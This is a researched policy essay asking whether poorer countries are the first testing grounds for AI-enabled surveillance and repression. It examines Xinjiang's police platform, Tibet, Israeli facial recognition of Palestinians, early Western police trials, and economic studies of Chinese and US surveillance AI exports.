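# Are lower-income countries the first testing grounds for AI-enabled repression? The record of surveillance technology exports

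## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

AI-enabled repression is a state's use of artificial intelligence to find, deter or punish political opposition. The same tools also serve ordinary policing. A camera network with face recognition can help police locate a car thief or the organiser of a march. Companies in China, the United States, Israel, Japan and several European countries sell such equipment to governments of every kind, rich and poor. Since the late 2010s, some campaigners and scholars have argued that people in poorer countries are the first to live with new surveillance technology, and that the same will be true of AI.

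In its strongest form, the claim describes a cycle. A supplier has a product that does not yet work well or would be illegal at home. It takes the product to a country where courts are weak and the government wants to watch its opponents. People there provide the data and are harmed by its errors. The supplier improves the product, then sells the finished version to richer countries.

Different writers make different parts of this claim. Gwagwa and Garbe, in *Exporting Repression*, come closest to making all of it. Writing soon after Zimbabwe's 2018 agreement with the Chinese facial recognition company CloudWalk, they argued that Beijing had begun to use developing countries "as laboratories to improve its surveillance technologies". Jili (2022), in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, similarly describes China's "testing and expansion" of facial recognition on the continent.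 Other scholars reach the idea through research on refugees and borders. Madianou (2019), in *The biometric assemblage*, describes the refugee camp as a laboratory. Petra Molnar called her report on migration control "Technological Testing Grounds", and CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, summarised its theme as experimentation in "gray zones" where people have few rights and officials have wide discretion.

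African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* and Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, both from 2026, are the newest advocacy essays to make the claim. They share whole passages and a funder, so they count as one source. They argue that AI makes repression cheaper where courts are already weak. That could be true even of the last country to buy a system, so neither essay is really about whether lower-income countries come first.

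### The premises

Weak law is part of nearly every version of the claim. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network studied smart-city surveillance in 11 African countries. Almost none of them has a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart city projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. When Gwagwa and Garbe wrote, fewer than a fifth of African countries had signed up to legal frameworks such as the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data. Richer countries also have gaps in their laws, though smaller ones, so a supplier could find lax rules at home. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, notes that US federal agencies searched millions of driver's licence photographs without the drivers' knowledge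 or consent.

The claim also implies that a failed trial in a poor country would do the supplier little harm. Madianou quotes the scholar Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, who argues that biometric registration of refugees leaves the risk of failure "outsourced to the global periphery". Gwagwa and Garbe discuss a more mixed case. After Kenya's 2017 presidential election, the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, complained to the French government about OT-Morpho, the French company that managed the results system, and the company agreed to an external audit. Gwagwa and Garbe expected openness to be harder to get from CloudWalk. If they are right, the consequences of failure for a supplier depend heavily on its home country, whatever the buyer's income.

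Refugees who will not register with an aid agency go without aid, so their consent means little, as Madianou argues. The UN's internal auditors found that in four of the five country operations they examined, refugees received less information than the refugee agency's own policy required. Many city residents do not know that the systems exist, so they cannot challenge them in court. African Arguments cites one sample in which only 38 percent of citizens knew that their governments had bought biometric, facial recognition or AI systems.

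The demand side of the argument is that unrest leads governments to buy surveillance technology. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, finds it logical that India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya would invest in surveillance, given the terrorism, insurgency or refugee inflows they face. CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation involved in the 11-country study, doubts that security threats explain the spending, because Senegal and Zambia face relatively little terrorism and have still invested heavily. On either account, governments have their own reasons to buy. But a government that fears protests next month wants equipment that already works somewhere else. Unrest therefore makes early repressive use more likely but, if anything, makes early trials less likely.

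Price would normally make poor states among the last to buy surveillance technology, but cheap credit removes that obstacle. Feldstein reports that soft loans often accompany Chinese sales pitches and matter most in countries such as Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan, which might otherwise go without the technology. In Mauritius, the terms of long-term Chinese finance required Chinese contractors, and the government turned to Huawei. This does not show that anyone in Beijing planned a testing programme. Jili concedes that the evidence for coordination between Chinese companies and the Chinese state is weak, and an official in Thailand's interior ministry told Feldstein that China had not offered AI and that Thais had to ask for it.

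The last premise concerns data. Facial recognition makes more mistakes on dark-skinned people when its training data underrepresents them. A Chinese company with access to African faces could correct this and gain an advantage over Western competitors, which is how Jili explains part of CloudWalk's interest in Zimbabwe. This is the most specific reason anyone gives for a supplier to go abroad, since a legal loophole in China would not provide the missing faces. It is less clear why the supplier must choose a poor country, since many rich countries also have dark-skinned citizens.

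### Three meanings of "tested first"

These premises all concern motive and opportunity. They do not establish whether the tests took place, and "tested first" can refer to three different events.

A *first trial* is the first use of a tool on a real population. Showing that a tool's first trial happened in a lower-income country requires a dated record, such as a contract or a police announcement, and no earlier deployment anywhere else. Feldstein reports that Huawei and Dahua worked with the Chinese government on pilots that targeted the Uyghur minority with emotion recognition and software that guesses ethnicity. If those pilots were the earliest, no foreign customer was the first to use those products.

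The claim is much harder to prove than to refute. Feldstein, who in 2019 compiled an index of AI surveillance across 176 countries, found it nearly impossible to establish which systems were in use in which year, and those dates are needed to show where a tool was used first. The answer also depends on what counts as one tool. If a face-matching program had run for years in Chinese railway stations before another government became the first to connect it to a national identity register, people on either side of the argument could cite it as evidence.

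*First repressive use* is the first use of a tool against political opponents. The presence of equipment does not prove such use, and Feldstein's index deliberately does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful use. Better evidence would be a court file, an internal document or a witness connecting the tool to the tracking or arrest of a named opponent. The location of cameras is weaker evidence than these, but stronger than their presence alone. According to CIPESA, smart cameras in Mozambique have reportedly been installed in areas of strong political opposition. This suggests an intention to target opponents but does not show that police used the footage to do so.

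An earlier case in a richer country would count against the claim. According to Feldstein, police in Baltimore used facial recognition cameras to monitor and arrest protesters in the 2010s. For the claim to hold for that tool, a lower-income country would need to have used it earlier, or Baltimore's use would have to count as riot policing rather than repression of dissent. Abuses are also easier to find in richer democracies, which tend to have stronger courts and media and better procurement records. An early case in a poor, closed state may go undetected, which biases the evidence against the claim.

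*Supplier learning* occurs when a supplier uses data or experience from one customer to improve what it sells to others. The customer can be an early or a late one. Evidence of supplier learning must show that data or experience left the customer, that the supplier's engineers used it, and that the product other buyers receive changed as a result. A contract that allows face images to leave the country shows only that the transfer was possible. A jump in accuracy on African faces after the transfer would be stronger evidence, provided that competitors without such access improved less. If the supplier obeyed rules that kept the data in the country, it could not have learned from the data, though its technicians could still have brought experience home. Jacobsen (2010), in *Making design safe for citizens*, offers roughly the right kind of evidence when she argues that using iris recognition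 on returning Afghan refugees served to correct the technology's performance.

A sale to a poor country does not by itself meet any of these definitions. *Do no harm* (Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald, 2017) defines experimentation as a structured process for testing and validating new products or approaches. It says that using a well-known and tested method in an unstable place does not make the method experimental, although the setting may add risk. On this definition, a camera system that already runs in dozens of Chinese cities is an ordinary export when it reaches an African capital. It may still be harmful, and people there may be worse off than any test subject because nobody is measuring what happens to them.

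Two qualifications make it harder for suppliers to claim that their work falls outside the definition. First, organisations rarely call their own trials experiments. Sandvik and colleagues found that aid agencies preferred the word "innovation", so the absence of the word "test" from a contract is weak evidence that no test took place. Second, a tool that is proven in one setting may still be untested in another. For example, facial recognition may work well on Chinese faces but never have been tried on Zimbabwean ones.

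The first-trial sense of the claim has a historical precedent. Sandvik and colleagues trace modern fingerprinting to colonial India, where British administrators in Bengal used it to make sure that only certified pensioners collected their monthly payments, and only once. The administrators tried a new technique on people who had little say in the matter, and it later became routine far beyond the colony. This case shows that a technology can spread this way, but it cannot show that AI does.

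### The tools, and what AI adds to them

The most visible surveillance export is the safe city system, which combines networked cameras, face and number-plate recognition, and a police control centre. Vendors also sell it under the name "smart city". Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns likely matches, each with a similarity score. A police officer or a preset threshold then turns the score into a decision.

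Internet monitoring often depends on deep packet inspection, in which equipment inside a network examines traffic so that the operator can identify, log, slow or block it. Spyware, secretly installed on a phone or computer, gives whoever placed it there access to the device's contents and the user's movements. Biometric identity systems store fingerprints, irises or faces. They can check a person against their own record or search the whole database for a match, and Madianou notes that searching the whole database carries the higher risk of error. African Arguments cites a 2025 count of 49 African countries with at least one such system. The remaining group is software that automatically analyses text and records. It sorts messages and social media posts or links one person's tax, telephone and bank files.

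Much of this can work without AI. Spyware can copy a phone's contents without machine learning, and AI matters afterwards, when somebody has to read what was copied. The same is true of government archives and of camera footage, which was useless in bulk when humans had to watch it. Bencherif borrows the historian Yuval Noah Harari's example of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, which never had enough staff to read millions of reports on millions of citizens every day. Software can now do a good part of that reading. Feldstein argues that rulers gain politically as well as financially, because a government that needs fewer watchers depends less on the loyalty of security forces that might turn on it.

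How much labour AI really saves is in dispute. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, base their doubts on the rarity of dissidents. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 percent of the time about threats and non-threats alike. It will catch nearly all of the ten. It will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 innocent people. Roughly one flag in a thousand is correct:

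10 × 0.99 ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

Someone must then check 10,000 names, so the clerks the software replaced come back as reviewers. If the state skips the checking, it punishes people more or less at random, which Anastasopoulos and Lian expect to cause anger. African Arguments is more pessimistic, arguing that where courts are slow and police treat a match as the truth, an error can itself become a political weapon.

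The arithmetic applies to prediction. It matters much less when the police already have a suspect and a photograph and want to find that person, a task that Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI does well. A government can therefore follow two hundred known organisers far more easily than it can discover unknown dissidents in a population of forty million.

### Income, regime and capacity

"Poorer" or "lower-income" countries here are those the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income. The Bank sorts economies each July by gross national income per person in the previous year. The thresholds in the table, from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), apply from July 2026 to June 2027. The table lists the countries that recur in the debate.

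| Class | Income per person, 2025 | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $1,175 or less | Ethiopia, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Kenya, Myanmar, Nigeria, Pakistan, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Kazakhstan, Mauritius, Mexico |
| High | More than $14,375 | None of these |

The low and lower-middle entries follow *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). The four upper-middle countries were in that class on the World Bank's list for the previous year, and none of them is among the six that the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) lists as changing class this July. Ethiopia was unclassified the year before because of a lack of data.

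In the table, China is an upper-middle-income country, so a first trial in Xinjiang is evidence against the idea that lower-income countries come first, even though many people would call China a developing country. Mauritius, often cited as an example of debt-financed surveillance, is not a lower-income country either. Countries also change class, so the relevant class for the historical record is the one a country had when it installed the system. Viet Nam and the Philippines left the lower-middle group this July. Togo left the low group largely because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which raised its measured income per head.

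Poor, authoritarian and badly governed countries are different groups, though writers on this subject often treat them as the same. A study that sorts buyers by regime therefore cannot settle a question about income. Feldstein groups 67 countries as "swing states", meaning hybrid regimes and weak democracies. The group includes Nigeria and India, which are lower-middle-income, and Singapore, which is wealthy. South Africa is an upper-middle-income democracy, and its AI surveillance runs on Huawei's algorithms and Hikvision's cameras, according to SSRC's *Flows Before Borders* (2026). In his earlier index, Feldstein called regime type a "poor predictor" of which countries adopt AI surveillance, but held that the quality of government matters most for whether they abuse it.

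State capacity, the ability to staff, connect and maintain a system, is a separate factor that complicates the premises. Poverty may weaken the courts that would stop a pilot, but it also tends to leave a government short of the engineers, reliable networks and usable records that a pilot needs. In 2019 fewer than a quarter of sub-Saharan African countries had AI surveillance, and Feldstein thought technological underdevelopment was the most likely reason. A supplier that wanted to learn from a pilot would have reason to prefer a customer with the staff and electricity to run it.

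Molnar, who writes about borders, points to another variable, the legal position of the people under surveillance. Her essay for the Goethe-Institut's *AI Surveillance* treats the desert between Arizona and Mexico as a site of experiment, although the United States is among the richest countries. Migrants there have fewer enforceable rights than the citizens around them and fewer means to defend the rights they have. On that view, the relevant factor is exclusion, which exists in rich and poor countries alike, and a first trial on asylum seekers at a European border would fit as well as one in a Kenyan refugee camp.

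## Tools first tried in the suppliers' own territories

If political exclusion matters more than poverty, new surveillance tools should appear first where a capable state controls people who cannot vote it out or take it to court, whatever the country's average income. Xinjiang, in north-west China, is an obvious place to test this. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there, and the authorities have run a campaign of mass detention since late 2016. Credible estimates put the number held in camps at up to a million.

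### Xinjiang's police platform

The campaign relies on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that merges records on nearly everyone in the region and sends officers the names of people to investigate. In 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use with IJOP. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered the app to find out what data it collected and which tasks it assigned to officers.

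Officers used the app to record personal details, from the colour of a car to a person's height in centimetres, and linked each entry to a national identity number. The platform added location data from phones, identity cards and vehicles, along with records of electricity use. People could be flagged for investigation for using more electricity than normal, carrying a phone registered to someone else, leaving their home district without police permission, or simply having a relative with a new phone number. The app also listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

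Human Rights Watch had no password for the live system, so it could see what officers looked for but not how the platform ranked people. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes part of that ranking process, drawing on a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers. Administrators questioned the people the system had tagged, worked out a risk score, often on a 100-point scale, and decided whom to detain. A person could lose points for growing a beard, for being between 15 and 55, or just for being Uyghur.

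According to a leaked police bulletin reported in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" centres, the official name for the camps, and criminally detained another 706. Together, these two groups made up about two-thirds of those flagged. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published them. Human Rights Watch later studied a leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture. Its analysis, which the free-expression network IFEX carried, strongly suggests that police detained the vast majority of flagged people for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

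The technology was crude. Company emails that Kang obtained show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people whom the software had rated high-risk. A former officer who checked identity cards found that the cameras often misidentified people. Superiors nonetheless told officers that "computers cannot lie".

The authorities in Xinjiang tolerated false alarms. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the regional government, told Kang that officials would rather seize thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. Xinjiang had also recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts, so it could suppress the anger that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect indiscriminate punishment to cause. Few poor states could afford the policing needed to tolerate so many errors.

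Xinjiang is a strong example of a first trial, with a few qualifications. Nobody has documented an earlier system that scored the population of an entire region and could trigger arrests, and engineers were still repairing the Xinjiang system while people were held in the camps. But much of the system was hardly AI. Flagging a phone registered to somebody else, for example, takes little more than linked databases. China was also already an upper-middle-income country when the system was in use. The most literal experiment involved emotion recognition. *Turning ghosts into humans* (Clarke, 2021) describes a man strapped by his wrists and ankles into a "tiger chair" so that software could learn to detect anxiety from small changes in his expression.

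### The platform's American ancestry

The platform's suppliers were Chinese. Procurement notices cited by Human Rights Watch list a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, and according to Kang's leaked emails, the analysis software came from Landasoft, a Shanghai-based company. Landasoft had earlier sold Chinese police, under licence, an intelligence program called i2, which IBM acquired in 2011. By 2015 Landasoft was marketing its own product, and one of its project managers wrote in an email that the Xinjiang platform was "developed based on i2". IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of i2 ever going to the Xinjiang police.

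Kang drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews, and concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the programme that digitised China's police. Nvidia and Intel helped the three largest Chinese camera companies add AI to their products until the US imposed sanctions. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese partner advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition".

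IBM, Dell, Intel and others responded that they had complied with export controls. IBM called any dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions". Followers of the Falun Gong religious movement have sued Cisco over the Golden Shield, and Cisco disputes the allegations.

IBM's work with Huadi is weaker evidence that surveillance tools are tried first in poorer countries than it first appears. It resembles the pattern campaigners describe, in which a company from a rich country builds a surveillance system for a poorer, authoritarian customer, and the World Bank still classed China as lower-middle-income in 2009. But American companies had already sold billions of dollars' worth of surveillance technology to their own government after the attacks of September 2001. The policing model that China's Ministry of Public Security adopted in 2003, which puts intelligence at the centre of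 every operational decision, came from British police in the 1990s, according to Human Rights Watch. A former Xinjiang police official also told Kang that the concepts "all came from the West".

In this case, a local reseller unexpectedly learned from the seller as well, copying its product and replacing it. Campaigners fear a cycle in which the seller improves its product at the customer's expense.

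### Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong

Chinese methods probably began in Tibet, although Xinjiang gets most of the attention. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, describes Tibet as widely recognised as the "prototype" and Xinjiang as the "scale-up". The International Campaign for Tibet's *China’s “Stability” Norm Entrepreneurship* goes further and calls Tibet the "foundational laboratory" of China's internal security apparatus. The group says the state developed methods there including closely spaced police stations, neighbourhood grids, preemptive policing and DNA databases. Most of these are ways of organising police work, and they could spread without any AI product.

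One well-studied digital tool in Tibet is a national product, not a local prototype. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024) examined a National Anti-Fraud Centre phone app that the authorities made Tibetans install, and found that it could collect data well beyond what fraud detection requires. Officials could therefore turn the app to political use.

Kondi built a dataset from government and corporate records covering Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. These records have an advantage over testimony because they show what the state itself chose to buy, and from whom. Police bureaus are the main buyers of AI-enabled biometric technology. They buy largely through domestic distributors, especially the three big Chinese telecommunications companies. Much of the equipment comes from manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview. Foreign companies remain in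 the supply chain, but China no longer depends on them as it did when IBM was drawing up plans with Huadi. Purchase records provide much less information about how the equipment is used, or whether the same model had already run somewhere else.

The mix of regions helps separate the effect of income from that of exclusion. Hong Kong is a high-income economy, and Kondi finds the same surveillance architecture there as in Tibet. But she also writes that the tools and tactics "extended into" Hong Kong, so the rich city came after the poorer frontier. That order fits the original claim, at least within China's borders, but legal differences probably explain it better than income does. Hong Kong had courts and a press that could object until Beijing curbed them, and people in Tibet and Xinjiang never had either.

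Some of this equipment was used on Tibetans in China before it was used on Tibetan refugees in Nepal, a lower-middle-income country. Thousands of Chinese cameras now cover Nepal's streets and have stifled the refugees' Free Tibet movement, according to an Associated Press story in The Journal.

### What police contracts did for Chinese companies

These cases show where the tools went, but they offer little evidence on whether suppliers gained from repression. The best evidence on that comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economics study of facial recognition across hundreds of Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. The paper combines 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

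They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy. In simplified form, their model is:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local controls

The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between places, such as a large or restive population, and the quarter effect removes national trends. β was about 0.20, with both variables measured in standard deviations. Roughly 18 additional unrest events in a quarter were associated with about 0.7 additional police AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

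Police might have been planning to buy anyway in places where they expected trouble. To account for this, the economists used the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets for reasons unrelated to a police department's budget. They isolated the part of unrest that local weather predicted on days when protests were happening elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, which makes it hard to argue that the link is a coincidence.

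It is hard to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that buy the most also have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how different prefectures responded to weather that favours protest. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and by at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no comparable difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from modern, well-run local government.

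This part of the study is less secure than the first. The stock of AI, unlike the weather, is not random, and police who buy a lot of software may also be doing other things to prevent protests. The unrest data come from news reports, so a force that became better at hiding protests would also appear to have prevented them. However, the economists found similar levels of unrest in separate counts, including one from Radio Free Asia.

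They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. This is some of the only systematic evidence on the dispute over labour between Feldstein on one side and Anastasopoulos and Lian on the other. It supports Feldstein's view, though the shift towards desk work fits the prediction that somebody has to review the software's output.

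The results for companies are the most direct evidence on supplier learning. In the study, a police contract counts as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. After its first such contract, a company produced about 10 more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. Companies whose first contract came from a non-police agency in a prefecture with similar unrest gained less, so connections in local government do not fully explain the increase.

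The police contractors were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely than those other companies to start exporting. That is a big difference in a field where few companies export at all, but the estimate is based on only 176 export deals that the economists identified. Some of the same economists have since studied which countries buy these exports.

Money could explain much of this, because any large contract pays for engineers. An earlier paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), isolates the role of data by comparing only companies that had won police contracts. It divides the contracts by how many surveillance cameras the prefecture already had, because more cameras should give a company more video of faces to train on. Companies with contracts in camera-rich prefectures released about two more commercial products over three years than the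 other companies, and the two groups had not differed before the contracts.

So suppliers do learn from police data, as the campaigners' cycle requires, but they can do it at home. The software gains reported in *AI-tocracy* remained when the economists excluded all contracts from Xinjiang. Data from ordinary Chinese cities, where millions of faces pass the cameras every day, was apparently enough. A company with access to that data has little need to test abroad, unless it wants something China cannot supply, such as the data on African faces that Jili thinks attracted CloudWalk to Zimbabwe.

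### The occupied Palestinian territories

Israel is a high-income country, but the World Bank classed the West Bank and Gaza as lower-middle-income when the Israeli army was introducing facial recognition in the West Bank. Palestinians there also cannot vote in Israel, which runs the checkpoints, so this case does not show whether poverty or political exclusion explains why the technology was used there.

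Dwoskin (2021) in The Washington Post described an Israeli army phone app called Blue Wolf. Soldiers photographed Palestinians, and the app matched each face against a military database and showed a colour that indicated whether to detain the person or let them go. Former soldiers said that units had competed to take the most photographs. Amnesty International (2023), in *Automated Apartheid*, documented a second system, Red Wolf, which scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron and enrols people without asking them. Amnesty also reported an Israeli commander's testimony that soldiers had to train the system until it could recognise Palestinians on its own. This testimony is about the closest thing in the public record to evidence of testing on a population. In East Jerusalem, Israeli police run face recognition through a camera network known as Mabat 2000.

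During the war that began in October 2023, the army extended the practice to Gaza. Frenkel (2024) reported in The New York Times that soldiers there used software from the Israeli company Corsight together with Google Photos, and that the software wrongly marked some civilians as wanted Hamas members.

In *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), the best-known account of this trade, the journalist Antony Loewenstein argues that Israeli companies develop weapons and surveillance tools under the occupation and then cite their use there to sell them abroad. Foreign police forces have less reason to worry that a product will fail if they hear that it already works on Palestinians. Loewenstein's evidence includes interviews, declassified documents and companies' marketing to buyers, for whom "battle-tested" is a selling point.

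This is persuasive for drones and other weapons, but the evidence for facial recognition is thinner. The nearest match is AnyVision, an Israeli company. NBC News reported in 2019 that its software ran at checkpoints where Palestinians cross into Israel while the company sold face recognition to customers elsewhere. A record in the occupied territories may reassure an interior ministry, but it may also deter American investors, and the connection did AnyVision commercial damage. Microsoft, which had invested in the company, commissioned an audit that confirmed the use at checkpoints but found that the technology did not power a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank. Microsoft still sold its stake in 2020.

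The Israeli army replies that these systems are part of routine security operations against terrorism. A sceptic could add that arms companies everywhere advertise combat use, and that a sales pitch is evidence of what the seller thinks will persuade buyers. To show that combat use wins sales, we would want buyers to explain why they chose an Israeli product over a Chinese or Japanese one. No export version of Blue Wolf or Red Wolf is publicly known, either. Both are military systems, and what their makers learned from them may have stayed in the army.

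### Early police trials in rich democracies

Police and local authorities in rich democracies were already using facial recognition in public by 2001. The London borough of Newham connected it to street cameras in 1998. In January 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl, and that summer they installed a system in Ybor City, the town's nightlife district. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the police logs and reported in *Drawing a Blank* (2002) that they showed false matches but no correct identifications. Tampa abandoned the system in 2003.

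British police tried again with newer software in June 2017, when South Wales Police used live facial recognition at the Champions League final in Cardiff. Of the 2,470 alerts, 2,297 were wrong. In March 2018 the force used it at an arms fair where people were protesting. One protester, Ed Bridges, took the force to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that its use of the technology had been unlawful. The Baltimore protests in Feldstein's example took place in 2015, before Xinjiang's platform was in full operation.

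Neither account fits these trials well. Newham was one of London's poorest boroughs, but Super Bowl crowds are neither poor nor politically excluded. Police seem to have tried the technology wherever they had the money and no law stood in the way. In the rich democracies, a newspaper, a civil liberties group or a judge could later find out that the system did not work and sometimes get it stopped, which nobody in Xinjiang could do.

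Lower-income countries were not the first to try basic police facial recognition, although China could count as the first testing ground if the much more accurate software of the mid-2010s is treated as a new tool. Xinjiang is relevant to first repressive use as well as first trial, because its police used risk scores to decide whom to detain across a whole population. The Palestinian cases are also relevant to both, although there a rich state was operating the tools in a poorer territory. The Chinese procurement research concerns supplier learning, which it traces to China before most of the companies had any foreign customers.

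## Which countries import AI surveillance

Mature democracies have imported more AI surveillance than other countries, although China's sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies. Both findings come from the largest study of this trade, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (latest version April 2025). The study examines regime type rather than income, so using its data to answer a question about income takes some extra work.

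### How the economists found the deals

Customs statistics have no product code for artificial intelligence, so Beraja and colleagues compiled their own record from public announcements. They began with the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 index, which lists 1,300 sources on 75 importing countries. They downloaded the sources automatically and used language software to identify the exporting country, importing country, company and year in each. A research assistant then checked whether each source described an actual deal, and 313 did.

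The economists next searched the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's report. These 15,351 further sources brought the total to 1,377 deals. Finally, they extended the search to 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. The finished dataset contains 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, with 36 exporting countries and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

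The human check makes false entries unlikely, but missed deals are harder to rule out. The economists tested for missed deals for one company, Google, by reading all 206 sources that the software had rejected, and found only two real deals. But Google gets far more press coverage than most suppliers, and no search can find a deal that nobody announced. Huawei has a commercial reason to publicise its sales, while Feldstein notes that other companies deliberately keep their documents out of public view.

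The dataset defines a deal broadly. It includes Huawei's safe city system in Laos, Bosch's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau, and an Israeli product that Brazil's federal police used to seize drug traffickers' assets. Sales to private companies count too, because many of those companies work for governments. A contract for one bridge counts as much as a contract for a whole capital. The economists know the price of only about 5 percent of the deals. Among those, the median price was $22.5 million for Chinese exports and $21.5 million for exports from other countries.

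These entries do not show whether the equipment was ever turned on or used against political opponents. They also exclude purchases from domestic suppliers, such as the Chinese police contracts analyzed in *AI-tocracy*. A ranking of importers therefore cannot show where a tool was first tested.

### What "more likely to import" means

The study sorts countries by their score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic. Countries that score 7 or more count as mature democracies. The table gives the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies. The last three rows are calculated from the study's figures.

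| Import deals per country | Mature democracies (48) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| China's share | 9% | 26% |
| US share | 13% | 9% |

The average mature democracy made more than twice as many deals as the average autocracy or weak democracy. A few heavy buyers pull that average up, since the standard deviation among mature democracies is 32.3 deals, against 8.5 among the other countries. China's share of deals is nearly three times as large among autocracies and weak democracies, but it made only 0.6 more deals with each of them on average. Most of the difference in share is because other suppliers sold them much less. If China had made just 1.6 deals with each of them, its share would still have been about 20 percent. Roughly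 two-thirds of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies involved neither a Chinese nor an American exporter.

Beraja and colleagues nonetheless write that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI". They mean more likely relative to what these countries import in other advanced fields. For comparison, they took UN trade data on 16 product groups linked to technologies such as robotics, drones and genomics. For every pair of countries and every technology, they recorded a 1 if the exporter sold that technology to the importer and a 0 if it did not. They then estimated this equation:

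trade(i, j, s) = β₀ + β₁ × weak(j) + β₂ × AI(s) + β₃ × weak(j) × AI(s) + controls(i, j) + error

Here *i* is the exporter, *j* the importer and *s* the technology. The variable weak(j) equals 1 if the importer is an autocracy or weak democracy, and AI(s) equals 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. The controls always include the size of both economies and the distance between them. Some versions add shared borders, languages, legal systems or colonial history.

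The estimate of β₁ is −0.038. An autocracy or weak democracy was thus 3.8 percentage points less likely to buy a given non-AI technology from a given exporter than a mature democracy with an economy of the same size, at the same distance. The estimate of β₃ is 0.033, with a standard error of 0.007, so the gap almost disappears for surveillance AI. Adding the two gives the difference for surveillance AI itself:

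−0.038 + 0.033 = −0.005

Autocracies and weak democracies were half a percentage point less likely than other countries to buy AI surveillance from any given exporter. They buy a lot of it relative to how few robots, drones and genomic products they import, which may well reflect a desire for political control, but that does not make them the main customers.

The comparison is also uneven because customs statistics capture most shipments of physical goods, whereas the AI data include only deals that somebody publicised. If autocracies hide a larger share of their AI purchases than democracies do, their true relative demand is higher than 0.033. The product groups are also a loose match for advanced technology, since they include steam turbines.

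### China's advantage and its tilt

The economists used the same kind of equation to compare exporters, replacing weak(j) with a variable for China, and estimated β₃ at 0.474 (standard error 0.030). For the average exporter other than China, an AI deal with a given country was about 36 percentage points less likely than trade in another frontier technology. For China, this gap was 47 points more favourable to AI. No other country's figure was close to China's, and the US figure was more than 10 points lower.

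China's advantage was just as large, at 0.494, when the economists dropped all US exports, so American companies keeping quiet about embarrassing sales does not appear to explain it. Among the largest economies, China had only about a tenth more deals than the United States, but it sold to 83 countries, compared with 57 for the United States.

In the economists' data on Chinese exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to have a surveillance AI deal with an autocracy or weak democracy than with a mature democracy, after allowing for distance and economic size. In other frontier technologies, it sold to both groups about equally. The standard error of the surveillance estimate is 10.3 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points. We can therefore be fairly confident that China's surveillance AI exports tilt towards less democratic countries,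 but much less sure by how much.

US exports showed no such tilt (estimate −0.015, standard error 0.077). In a regression covering both exporters, the difference between them was 0.324 (standard error 0.103). This direct comparison is the study's best evidence that Chinese sales differ from US sales.

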